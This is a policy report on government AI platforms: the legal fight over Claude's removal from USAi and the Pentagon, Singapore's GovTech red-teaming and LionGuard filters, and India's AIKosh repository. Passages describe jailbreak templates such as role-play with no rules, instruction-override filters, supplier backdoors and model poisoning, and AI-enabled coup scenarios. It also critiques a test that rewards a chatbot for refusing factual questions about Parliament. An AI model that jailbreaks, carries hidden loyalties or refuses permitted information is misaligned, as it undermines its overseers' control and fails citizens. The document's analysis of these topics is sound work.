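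USAi's users probably lost little. If the line-up had not changed since September 2025, they still had models from five other companies, and someone drafting a memo could switch within minutes. Agencies that were comparing Claude with its rivals had to stop, which defeated part of the purpose of a testing platform. They also had no transition period, although the president had allowed six months for agencies that relied more heavily on Claude.

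Agencies that had built Claude into their work lost more. The nuclear security agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models, and health department staff had to find out which systems depended on Claude and look for alternatives. One company that served the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model. Lin's ruling cites Anthropic's estimate that the ban would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, but gives no figure for the agencies' lost work. By April, according to news reports Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

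### Why the district court ruled for Anthropic

On 27 August, Lin gave Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on most of its claims. The main claim was that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. To win on that claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

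Lin found the motive in the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael, in his memorandum justifying the designation, had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that even if Anthropic had kept quiet, its refusal to change the contract would have led to the same assessment. Lin did not believe this, because the limits had been in place for two years, during which the department had given Anthropic a top secret clearance. The day after Hegseth finalised the designation, Michael had also emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

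Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as a buyer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this case went beyond buying, because Hegseth had also forbidden contractors to deal with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military. The government conceded that no statute gave him that power. Lin added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient standard for buyers.

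The government also failed to follow the required procedure. Before designating a supplier, the secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth asserted that there were none but did not discuss any alternatives. The department's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the four-page assessment instead, while he was still negotiating the contract, and dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Anthropic had no chance to reply before the ban. The government argued that the company could seek reconsideration afterwards, but that is normally enough only in an emergency, and the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

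A chance to reply would have let Anthropic correct Michael's warning that it could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't see the department's prompts, that it can't change or shut down a model the department has deployed, and that the department tests each new model before deploying it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many defence suppliers could in theory do the same with an update, and that Anthropic differed from them only in having questioned and criticised the department.

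The agencies claimed they were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping" and choosing among optional models. Lin rejected this because they had openly stated that they were carrying out the president's order. A shared platform's operator would be much harder to challenge if it gave no reason or cited a performance problem, especially under GSA's October contract clause, which includes a right to suspend a model at any time. The Constitution would still forbid retaliation, but a supplier might have to prove the motive without public statements as evidence.

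Lin's judgment does not require any agency to use Claude, and agencies can still end their contracts with Anthropic for lawful reasons. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, accepted that courts may review national security decisions. But he argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a key supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

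### The case the government won

The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged that decision separately in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused on 8 April to suspend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

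On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

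The two courts disagreed about how much evidence a government needs before it can call a supplier a risk. Lin read the law as aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas and Rao suggested at the hearing in Washington that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier were enough. Judges are badly placed to decide how much risk a military should accept, and the government rarely has proof of what a supplier will do. But all large AI models are somewhat unpredictable, so on this view an official could exclude almost any AI company by declaring that they no longer trust it.

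On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

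| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The president's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors and a Pentagon designation | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the orders for the time being | 8 April: left the exclusion in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government |
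| Latest position | The government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold in October | The request for a rehearing was undecided on 20 November |

The Washington ruling concerns the Pentagon's own systems and contractors. It does not revive the president's order, which was GSA's reason for removing Claude from USAi.

### An export-control order that needed no platform

The president's order left private customers free to use Claude, but export controls could affect them too. On 12 June the Commerce Department used these controls, which limit what technology may go to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

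In the same month, an executive order had set up a framework under which companies can give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order describes this as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the framework is a licensing system in practice.

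A government can deny people a model through an export order, so closing USAi would do little to protect access to AI. But the platform gives officials a quieter method. GSA can remove a model by changing its own system, while an export order works only if the company complies. Customers notice and ask why when a company withdraws a product from sale, but civil servants may be the only people who notice when a model disappears from an office platform, and they often can't complain in public.

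### Exclusive control of AI inside a state

A government that controls access to AI might also keep the best systems for itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines this danger and argues that anyone who seizes power illegally has so far needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would need far fewer people and a refusal would matter less.

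Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that the military later adopts. Or a small group in a company or government could have sole access to AI with superhuman skill in planning, persuasion, weapons design or cyberattacks, and use it to gain power before others could respond. Their proposed remedies include sharing advanced systems among several independent parties, testing models for hidden loyalties and buying critical systems from several suppliers.

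Little of this applies to USAi today. It offers commercial models from several companies, and during the five weeks without Claude its users had access to fewer models than the public did. The argument also depends on AI that can replace large numbers of soldiers and officials, which is much harder than summarising documents.

The Pentagon dispute is more relevant. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare keeps human soldiers in a position to refuse an unlawful order. But Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude. A leader willing to break the law would also break a contract. At most, the limits would have given an official a written rule to cite when refusing an order.

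The argument also supports part of the government's case. Davidson and colleagues worry about company leaders who could secretly control military systems, and Michael warned of a "black box" with hidden backdoors. The evidence did not support this fear about Anthropic, but the government should take it seriously with every supplier, including those that accept its terms. Independent testing protects better than trusting a company's attitude.

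Having several suppliers helped USAi's users keep working when one was removed, but it does less to restrain a government. If officials punish a company for insisting on limits, other companies have a reason to accept "any lawful use". If they all accept those terms, having several suppliers restrains officials no more than having one. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar punishment.

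So far the courts have been a stronger check. Judge Lin's injunction brought Claude back to GSA's services, but the D.C. Circuit upheld its exclusion from the military, the institution that matters most to anyone planning a coup.

The June framework comes closer to exclusive access than USAi does. For up to 30 days before release, only the developer, the government and any early testers have the model. This is useful for testing, and a month is short. If officials then blocked the release but kept using the model, they would have the kind of advantage that Davidson and colleagues describe. A rule could forbid this, but a model too dangerous to sell may also be the best tool for finding security holes before attackers do.

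## Singapore's shared testing and filtering tools for government AI

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) makes AI tools for the country's 150,000 public officers and helps other agencies test and filter the applications they build. GSA's USAi puts models, evaluations and logs on one platform, while GovTech offers separate services that agencies can combine. GovTech has published much more than GSA about how well its filters work, including several failures.

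### What officers can use and what they must use

Pair is a chat assistant that runs on the same models as ChatGPT, according to GovTech's *Features & Roadmap*. Open Government Products, an independent division of GovTech, launched it in 2023. About 100,000 officers were using it by May 2025, according to an article on Magzter, a digital newsstand. The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) reports that more than half of all officers use Pair regularly. Officers have also used AIBots, another GovTech platform, to build thousands of experimental chatbots, for example to answer personnel queries.

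Litmus and Sentinel are for application developers. Litmus sends hostile prompts to an application to find its weaknesses before launch. Sentinel filters prompts and answers while people use the application.

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) told Parliament in May that AI tools undergo safety and accuracy testing before officers use them, but it did not name a tool that agencies must use for this. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring What Matters*, GovTech's main paper on testing, that teams can also run evaluations and set up guardrails on their own. Testing is therefore compulsory, but Litmus and Sentinel do not appear to be. However, GovInsider reports in *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* that Sentinel is built in when an agency gets commercial models through GovTech's PlatformAI service.

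Pair and AIBots are also optional, but officers have a strong reason to use Pair because they are not allowed to enter sensitive information into unapproved systems.

GovTech is adding central controls for AI agents. In June 2026 some officers were testing its AI Assistant Desk, which screens prompts and outputs for offensive language and can stop agents from deleting files or emailing outsiders (Human Resources Director's *New AI tool suite for Singapore's public officers underway*). A registry will record who owns each agent and what it does (GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents*). If an agent sends a false letter to a resident, the registry should show who to ask about it. The registry will also give GovTech a list of what each officer has automated.

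### From a list of risks to a live filter

Developers building a government chatbot that answers residents' questions about housing grants would first choose which risks to test. Goh and colleagues sort these risks into undesirable content (such as hate speech, sexual content and self-harm), specialised advice (legal, financial or medical) and political content. Developers can skip tests that don't fit the application. For example, a chatbot that teaches biology could skip the medical advice test because it has to discuss medical matters. The housing chatbot would probably need the tests on legal and financial advice.

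For a pilot with two public-facing chatbots, GovTech wrote 1,600 basic test prompts and inserted them into attack templates to make 33,600 harder ones, an average of 21 versions of each. One well-known template tells the model to play a character with no rules. Some prompts are in Singlish, the everyday Singaporean English that mixes in Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects, because a model that refuses a request in standard English may fail to refuse it in Singlish.

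The tester sends prompts to the finished application and looks only at the answers, so the test covers the standing instructions, added documents and guardrails as well as the model.

Another language model then judges whether the chatbot refused each request. The safety score is the share of prompts that the chatbot handled safely. Goh and colleagues chose refusal as the measure because an agency may not want its chatbot to give certain answers even if they are harmless. They recommend checking the judge against human reviewers but publish no error rate for the judge in their pilot.

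The test counts refusals as safe, even for factual questions about politics. One example prompt in the political category asks for a summary of that day's session of Parliament. A chatbot passes if it declines and fails if it gives an accurate summary. GovTech's reason is that public servants must stay out of politics. That is sensible for a housing chatbot, but the same test would reward a general assistant for refusing to tell citizens about their legislature.

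The tests have no fixed pass mark. Goh and colleagues advise teams to treat the first score as a baseline, read the failures and decide how much risk to accept. If the housing chatbot scored 95% on all 35,200 prompts, it would still have given 1,760 unsafe answers, and the agency would have to judge whether those were rude jokes or instructions for fraud. A low score does not block a launch, since measures such as a login requirement can discourage attacks. In the pilot, the tests exposed risks early enough for developers to fix them before release, but GovTech did not publish either chatbot's score.

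After launch, Sentinel can check both the resident's message and the chatbot's reply. GovTech lists filters for offensive language, off-topic messages, attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, and personal data. Developers set how confident a filter must be before it acts, and they can vary the response by severity. Goh and colleagues suggest a warning for discriminatory language and an immediate ban for outright hate speech, so a filter's mistake could cut someone off from a government service.

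Goh and colleagues recommend repeating the tests periodically after launch. Litmus can also run them automatically whenever developers change the code, which helps catch small edits to the standing instructions that weaken the chatbot's defences.

### How LionGuard learned Singlish

The filter for offensive language is LionGuard, which GovTech trained because commercial filters often misclassify Singlish. Foo and Khoo (2024) describe the first version in *LionGuard*. They collected 8.9 million comments from Reddit and HardwareZone, a Singaporean forum, and selected 138,000 of them, half from threads likely to contain abuse. Three language models labelled each comment, and the main classifier was trained only on comments on which all three agreed.

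Foo and Khoo compared the filters on the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect filter scores 1. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the filter flags. LionGuard scored 0.819, against 0.675 for OpenAI's moderation service, 0.588 for Google's Perspective and 0.459 for Meta's LlamaGuard.

At the usual cut-off, LionGuard caught more unsafe text than OpenAI's filter (recall of 0.81 against 0.56) but raised more false alarms (precision of 0.63 against 0.74). If 80 comments in 1,000 were unsafe, roughly the share in the data, LionGuard would catch 65 and wrongly flag 38, while OpenAI's filter would catch 45 and wrongly flag 16. If misuse were as rare as in the earlier false-alarm example, nearly all of LionGuard's flags would be wrong.

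People also disagree about what counts as unsafe, so no filter can match everyone's judgment. Foo and Khoo paid 95 workers to label 11,997 comments, with three workers labelling each one, and all three agreed on "safe" or "unsafe" only 52.9% of the time.

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used far less data, 26,207 texts, most of them local comments. An OpenAI model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small classifier sorts the lists into six kinds of harm. Retraining the classifier takes under two minutes on an ordinary processor, so GovTech can respond quickly to new slang. Local data made the biggest difference. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100) of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets alone. However, GovTech can't inspect or control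 the OpenAI model, and would have to retrain and retest LionGuard if OpenAI changed it.

The definitions of harm follow Singaporean law. Foo and Khoo's first version of LionGuard counted hatred based on sexual orientation as hateful content. The labelling instructions for LionGuard 2 class abuse about someone's sexuality as an insult, because Singaporean law does not protect that trait. LionGuard 2 can still flag the abuse, but an agency that blocked only hate speech would let it through.

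### Comparison with commercial filters

Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2 with other filters on 17 sets of texts. The table shows some of the F1 scores. The Singlish and Tamil texts come from RabakBench, which GovTech built with the Singapore University of Technology and Design.

| Filter | Singlish | Tamil | English (BeaverTails) | English (OpenAI's test set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
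| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 | 65.4 | 77.1 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | not supported | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 70.6 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 | 51.3 | 74.8 |
| Meta LlamaGuard 4 | 60.6 | 73.0 | 67.0 | 77.5 |

LionGuard 2 has a large lead in Singlish on RabakBench, but the way GovTech built the benchmark favours it. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 293 of the 1,341 Singlish texts came from attacks designed to fool particular filters. These included filters from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, but not LionGuard 2. The three language models that labelled RabakBench also labelled LionGuard 2's training data, so the filter was trained to reproduce the judgements of the same models that labelled the test.

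A bigger problem is that 76.6% of the texts in RabakBench are unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would have perfect recall and an F1 score of about 87. LionGuard 2 scores only slightly higher. Among the four general English sets, it came first only on the two that contain nothing but unsafe prompts. These tests show that LionGuard 2 catches a lot of harmful text, but they give little idea of how often it would block an officer's ordinary request.

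LionGuard 2 may flag too much. On 10% of RabakBench's Singlish texts, it gave an overall verdict of "unsafe" without flagging any of its six categories. A developer who relied on the overall verdict would block those texts without being able to tell users why. Chua and colleagues found that most filters also misread a Singlish expression of frustration about jumping onto the metro track as a sign of self-harm.

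GovTech also asked native speakers to write 391 difficult cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. LionGuard 2 was the most accurate of six filters in Chinese (85.5%) and Malay (79.5%), but its accuracy in Tamil, one of Singapore's four official languages, was only 40.7%. Flagging every Tamil case would have been right two-thirds of the time. GovTech had tried training on machine-translated Tamil, but that made the results worse. Tan and colleagues report these results openly, so an agency with many Tamil-speaking users can see that it needs another filter.

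Newer filters may be a better choice. Chua and colleagues tested 13 filters, not including LionGuard 2, and Alibaba's open Qwen3Guard scored 83 in Tamil and 82 on average across the four languages. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a rival test for South-East Asian languages, criticises RabakBench for relying on forum comments, in which people are mostly talking to each other and not to a chatbot. GovTech rewrote some comments as chatbot requests, but rewritten insults still don't closely resemble residents' questions about services such as housing grants.

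### TraceTogether and the promise about data

A filter that checks every message also creates a store of messages that someone could use for another purpose. Tan and colleagues write that GovTech monitors how government applications use LionGuard to spot abuse, but they don't mention how long it keeps the records or whether they include the text of messages. Foo and Khoo suggested that the filter could keep learning from live data. Singapore's contact-tracing programme shows that data collected for a purpose people accepted can later be used for another.

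The government launched TraceTogether in 2020. Its app and token recorded which users had been near each other, and the government promised to use the data only to contain the coronavirus. On 4 January 2021 the Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) told an MP that the Criminal Procedure Code let the police obtain "any data", including TraceTogether's, for criminal investigations. By then 78% of the population was using the programme. According to *Singapore to pass laws on contact-trace data use for law enforcement* (Koh, 2021), the government replaced the promise on the website with a statement about police access.

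After a public outcry, the government acknowledged "our error" in not saying that the code applied (MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021)). Within weeks, Parliament passed a law that allowed public agencies to use personal contact-tracing data only for contact tracing, except in police investigations of seven categories of serious crime, including murder, rape and drug trafficking (Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021)). Adding to those categories would require another vote in Parliament (South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*).

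The law gave the police more access than the promise had allowed, but less than the Criminal Procedure Code did. The police seem to have used this access sparingly. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' later *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, the home affairs minister said that they had asked for the data only once, for a murder in May 2020. At that time, the public did not know that the police could ask for it.

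This purpose limitation failed without anyone breaking a rule, because it was only a statement on a website and a general police power overrode it. The new law solved the problem only for the contact-tracing systems it covers, and it left out anonymised and aggregated data, according to Smart Nation's *Key Legislative Amendments in COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*. By the ministry's reasoning, the police could also obtain an officer's prompts to Pair or a resident's conversation with a government chatbot. A similar law for AI logs would have to list the permitted uses before the logs grow, because the government is unlikely to give up useful evidence afterwards.

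### The law on sharing between agencies

The Personal Data Protection Act, Singapore's main privacy law, applies to the private sector. Government agencies come under the Public Sector (Governance) Act of 2018, so the commission that enforces the privacy law against companies cannot enforce it against ministries.

The 2018 act lets agencies share data with each other for seven purposes. According to OpenGov Asia, a minister can direct them to share it for purposes such as saving money or upholding the values of the public service. Purposes this broad would cover many uses of AI logs. The agency's own minister, or someone the minister appoints, must authorise the sharing (Malay Mail, 2025), but the decision still rests with the government that wants the data.

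The act is stricter than the privacy law in some respects. For example, individual officers who break its rules can face criminal penalties. The government also tightened its safeguards after hackers stole the personal data of 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, a public healthcare group, in 2018. These rules deter an officer from looking up a neighbour's records, but they don't prevent uses that a minister has authorised.

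In January 2026 Parliament amended the act to let agencies also share data with partners outside government. The change will take effect on a date to be announced (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Public Sector (Governance) (Amendment) Bill allowing public sector agencies to share data*, 2026).

### Who checks GovTech

GovTech's *AI and Data in Singapore's Government* describes the agency as "both the builder of government AI and a steward of the standards". This dual role has a practical advantage, because GovTech's engineers know local slang that an outside auditor might miss. But GovTech also has an interest in its chatbot Pair succeeding and launching on time, and it decides for itself which failures it can tolerate.

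GovTech has let outsiders check part of its work. It released LionGuard 2's classifier and some of its training data, and researchers can test any filter with RabakBench. The live services are harder to examine because only government applications can use LionGuard through AI Guardian, and outsiders can't see the thresholds agencies set.

MPs can ask questions, but the answers have been general. When one asked in August 2026 how many agencies had deployed generative AI, MDDI replied that almost 70% of officers used AI regularly and that the number of systems was not a meaningful measure. It said agencies assess the benefits, costs and risks of their own systems within government-wide requirements. In the United States, GSA at least has help from CAISI, a separate body, though within the same government.

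Singapore could open its testing to scrutiny without giving attackers much help. Agencies could publish each public chatbot's score by type of risk, the date of the test and the topics it must refuse. They would need to keep the prompts secret so that developers couldn't train a chatbot to pass them. An independent body could run a second, private set of prompts and check the refusals, including those about Parliament.

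## India's AIKosh repository of models and data

AIKosh is a public website where people can download datasets and AI models. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) launched it on 6 March 2025 under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion). The IndiaAI Division of Digital India Corporation, a government body under the ministry, runs the site.

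USAi and Singapore's filters handle users' prompts. AIKosh's operator has influence mainly when it lists a file and when someone downloads it. After that, the model runs on the user's own computer, where the operator can't filter prompts, log answers or switch anything off. An AIKosh outage would do little harm to someone who already has the files.

### What the platform holds

| | Datasets | Models | Registered users | Downloads |
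|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (launch) | over 300 | over 80 | – | – |
| December 2025 | 5,500 | 251 | 11,000 | 26,000 |
| February 2026 | over 9,500 | 273 | – | – |
| 2 August 2026 | 13,970 | 329 | 26,951 | 55,706 |

The launch figures come from the ministry's press release, reproduced in The Samikhsya's *MeitY launches AIKosha, a secured platform that provides a repository of datasets*. The February figures come from PIB, the government's press office, and the others from Sachdeva's *Accessing AI Data*, an article for the Indian think tank IMPRI.

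The August figures work out to about four downloads per item. Sachdeva notes that the ministry set no targets and that nobody has published evidence of how useful the files are. But Sachdeva also reports that the startup Sarvam AI and the government-backed project BharatGen have trained language models on AIKosh data.

According to AIKosh's *User Manual*, registered users can also write and run Python code in the platform's sandbox, an online notebook, and fetch datasets automatically through its programming interface. Because the notebook runs on the platform's machines, the operator can observe users more closely. AIKosh's *Privacy Policy* allows the operator to temporarily keep anything they create or upload there.

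### What the operator checks before listing a file

Only organisations may contribute to AIKosh, whether government departments, universities, companies or non-profits. Each must register with a tax or company document that the platform team verifies, so the operator can trace every file to a legal entity. Sachdeva objects that limiting contributions to organisations shuts out freelance data scientists.

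A contributor uploads a file, describes it and chooses a licence. If the file is a dataset, the software calculates a quality score. An administrator in the contributor's organisation and then the platform's administrators must approve publication. IndiaAI's *What is AIKosh?* describes automated and manual checks for compliance, "ethical alignment" and technical completeness. IndiaAI's *Expressions of Interest (EOI) for AIKosh Partners for Dataset Contributions* (2025) lists the criteria for datasets as a complete description, an eligible organisation, and consistency with the law and the platform's aims.

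AIKosh's published rules don't require a safety test, so neither the contributor nor the platform team has to measure how often a language model gives dangerous instructions before it is listed. The AIKosh website mentions security checks, but these would normally look for problems such as malicious code in a file, not harmful answers from a model. AIKosh's *Terms of Use* state that the operator "does not actively pre-screen Content". This is hard to reconcile with the manual checks, unless the reviewers check only the format and paperwork and leave the content to the contributor.

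Safety testing hardly matters for many models on AIKosh. The upload form offers dozens of categories, including translation and image classification, and attacking a crop-disease classifier with hostile prompts would be pointless. But the categories also include large language models and face recognition, where the risks are greater. The published description of each model lists its authors, licence, type and sector. The ministry could easily add a field for safety results, which would let users see which developers had done no testing.

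A compulsory test would also have to apply to a fixed version of the model. Contributors can import models from the public hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face. AIKosh fetches the latest version from GitHub by default, and a description and a link from Hugging Face. If the files stay on the outside site, a developer could replace them after the review.

### Who gets access and what the operator learns

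Anyone can browse the catalogue. To download a file, users must register through MeriPehchaan, a state identity service, or through a separate login for government employees. The contributor decides whether a file is open to all registered users, restricted or private. A user who wants a restricted file must give a reason. If the contributor hasn't answered after five days, the user can appeal, and after another five days the request goes to the platform's support team. Contributors can revoke permission, but they can't retrieve copies that users have already downloaded.

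AIKosh's operator can end a user's access "with or without cause" and without notice, but a user who has already downloaded the files would lose less than someone cut off from a hosted chatbot.

AIKosh records users' names, contact details, internet addresses, clicks and the pages they visit. The privacy policy permits the operator to use this information for security and legal compliance, as well as for research and developing new services, and sets no general time limit. Contributors may learn the name and email address of each person who downloads their files, which lets a university follow up with users of its data but also lets a ministry identify a journalist who downloaded its school attendance figures.

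AIKosh's rules are stricter for discussion pages than for files. The operator bans political opinions in discussions and permanently bars users from them after a third violation. Users may discuss bias in a dataset, so moderators would decide whether a complaint that an official survey undercounts a religious minority is technical criticism or a banned political opinion.

### The safety institute and the 2025 guidelines

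India has an AI Safety Institute, but AIKosh's published rules give it no role in deciding what the repository lists. The institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission's Safe and Trusted AI programme, which has ₹20.46 crore (about $2.5 million) over five years. This is 0.2% of the Mission's budget, compared with 44% for computing power.

The ministry's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 don't fill the gap. They rely on existing laws, voluntary standards and self-certification by companies, according to *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), a report by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), a Washington think tank, and the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights group in New Delhi. The ministry reasoned that current risks don't justify a separate AI law and that heavy rules would hold back a young industry. CSOH and IFF reply that people harmed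 by an AI system will struggle to prove it if developers don't have to disclose how the system works. The guidelines also propose no independent oversight of the government's own use of AI in welfare or policing.

On 1 March 2024 the ministry imposed a much stricter rule, telling platforms to obtain explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable models. A minister had accused Google of breaking India's rules for online platforms after its Gemini model answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Companies protested, and the ministry soon dropped the permission requirement and asked for warning labels instead. The requirement might have become a nationwide admission test for models, but officials introduced it after a political embarrassment, so developers have reason to doubt that officials would have used it only for safety.

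### Subsidised computing power

The ministry opened the IndiaAI Compute Portal on the day it launched AIKosh. Researchers and startups can use the portal to request time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train models. Companies own the GPUs, and the ministry subsidises their use. Agrawal (2025), in *Govt opens portals to fuel India's AI mission*, counted more than 14,000 GPUs from 10 companies at the launch. By December 2025 there were over 38,000, at ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour, according to PIB. Applicants upload proof of eligibility and describe their project, and a committee may review larger requests, according to CitizenNest's unofficial *IndiaAI Compute and AIKosha Guide for Students and Developers*.

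By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU hours, according to the news agency ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The average is about 39,000 hours per project, but some of the largest subsidies went to startups building their own foundation models (large general models that others can adapt). The government has chosen 20 proposals to build such models. ANI's July report lists Sarvam AI, with models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training); Gnani.AI, with a speech model; and BharatGen.

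In November, the Mission released two more models, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). The company Chariot Artificial Intelligence also launched a family of models under the Mission that month, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

No developer has to use AIKosh, but a startup that trains a very large model may not be able to afford the chips at market prices. It then depends on the ministry to approve each request for support. The Mission chose its first 12 startups for support from more than 500 proposals, according to PIB. The government can also become a part-owner of a startup, because it covers up to 25% of computing costs through a mix of grants and equity (PIB's fact sheet of February 2026).

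The ministry could therefore ask startups for things that no law requires, such as listing their models on AIKosh or sharing training data. It could also tell a founder that the next request for GPU hours would go more smoothly if the chatbot avoided certain questions about the prime minister. The ministry is not known to have done this, but a startup waiting for more GPU hours might soften its chatbot's answers without being asked.

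The ministry could also use this leverage to make models safer, by requiring the 20 foundation-model developers to pass a safety test in return for their subsidy. This would cover the models that most need testing without burdening people who upload datasets such as rainfall tables. It would miss developers who pay for their own chips, but a test required for listing on AIKosh would miss any developer who never listed a model there.

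### Re-identification: a worked example

The government's main response to surveillance concerns is that AIKosh is for non-personal data. In MeitY's *Monetisation of Non-Personal Data* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, junior minister Jitin Prasada said that the platform would not sell data and that data owners would set the conditions of access. The ministry also has a good case for sharing data, because India's datasets were scattered across ministries and institutions. Verma's *IndiaAI Datasets Platform (AIKosh) 2025* describes how developers fell back on Western collections that represent Indian languages and conditions poorly. At a workshop in August 2026, officials again argued for opening up the country's data and using it responsibly, according to News On Air's *IndiaAI Mission organises workshop on AIKosh to strengthen India’s AI-ready data ecosystem* (2026).

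Anonymisation is the weak point because, as with USAi's redacted prompts, people can still be identified from a dataset without names. Re-identification usually involves matching the remaining details to another list that includes names.

Suppose a hospital publishes its admissions for a postal area with 30,000 residents. The records contain each patient's date of birth, sex and diagnosis, but no names. If residents' birth dates are spread evenly over 75 years, there are about 27,400 possible dates and, with two sexes, 54,800 combinations. The chance that no other resident shares a particular patient's combination is

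(1 − 1/54,800)^29,999 ≈ 0.58.

Anyone with a full list of residents' names, sexes and birth dates can identify about 58% of the patients with certainty.

The hospital might respond by publishing only the year of birth. About 200 people would then share each of the 150 combinations, and the list of names would no longer be enough to identify a patient. But suppose the records also give the date of admission, and residents go to hospital once every 20 years on average. The chance that any of the other 199 people was admitted on the same day is under 3%, so a neighbour who knows the patient's age and remembers when the ambulance came could find the diagnosis about 97% of the time.

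AIKosh's operator could catch many such cases by counting how many people share each combination of details and rejecting any dataset in which the smallest group is too small. The published rules don't include this check. AIKosh offers contributors optional tools to improve a dataset before they upload it.

Government offices hold many of the named records that can be used to identify people in anonymised data, so anonymity protects people less against the state than against others. AIKosh adds little to the state's power when a dataset comes from a ministry, because the ministry still has the original. The greater danger with these datasets is that an employer or insurer will download them and identify people. The state gains more from datasets that private hospitals and companies contribute.

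### The data protection law and police surveillance

If an official put names back on a dataset from AIKosh, the records would again be personal data under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, but the act gives the state wide exemptions. Under section 17, the central government can exempt any state body it names from the whole act, on grounds such as national security, public order and friendly relations with foreign states. Most duties and rights under the act also don't apply when anyone processes data to prevent, detect or investigate an offence. State bodies don't have to erase data when they no longer need them, or when a person asks. Section 7 lets the state use certain data it already holds to provide benefits, licences and other services without new consent.

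A 2019 bill would have made it a crime to re-identify people in anonymised data without consent, but the 2023 act contains no such offence.

CSOH and IFF describe how Indian authorities already use data and AI. Delhi's police have used a crime-mapping system for almost a decade. Researchers who studied it between 2017 and 2019 found that its data reflected caste, religious and class biases, which led to overpolicing in areas where vulnerable groups live. The police also bought a facial recognition system to help find missing children, and its use came to light during protests against a citizenship law in 2019.

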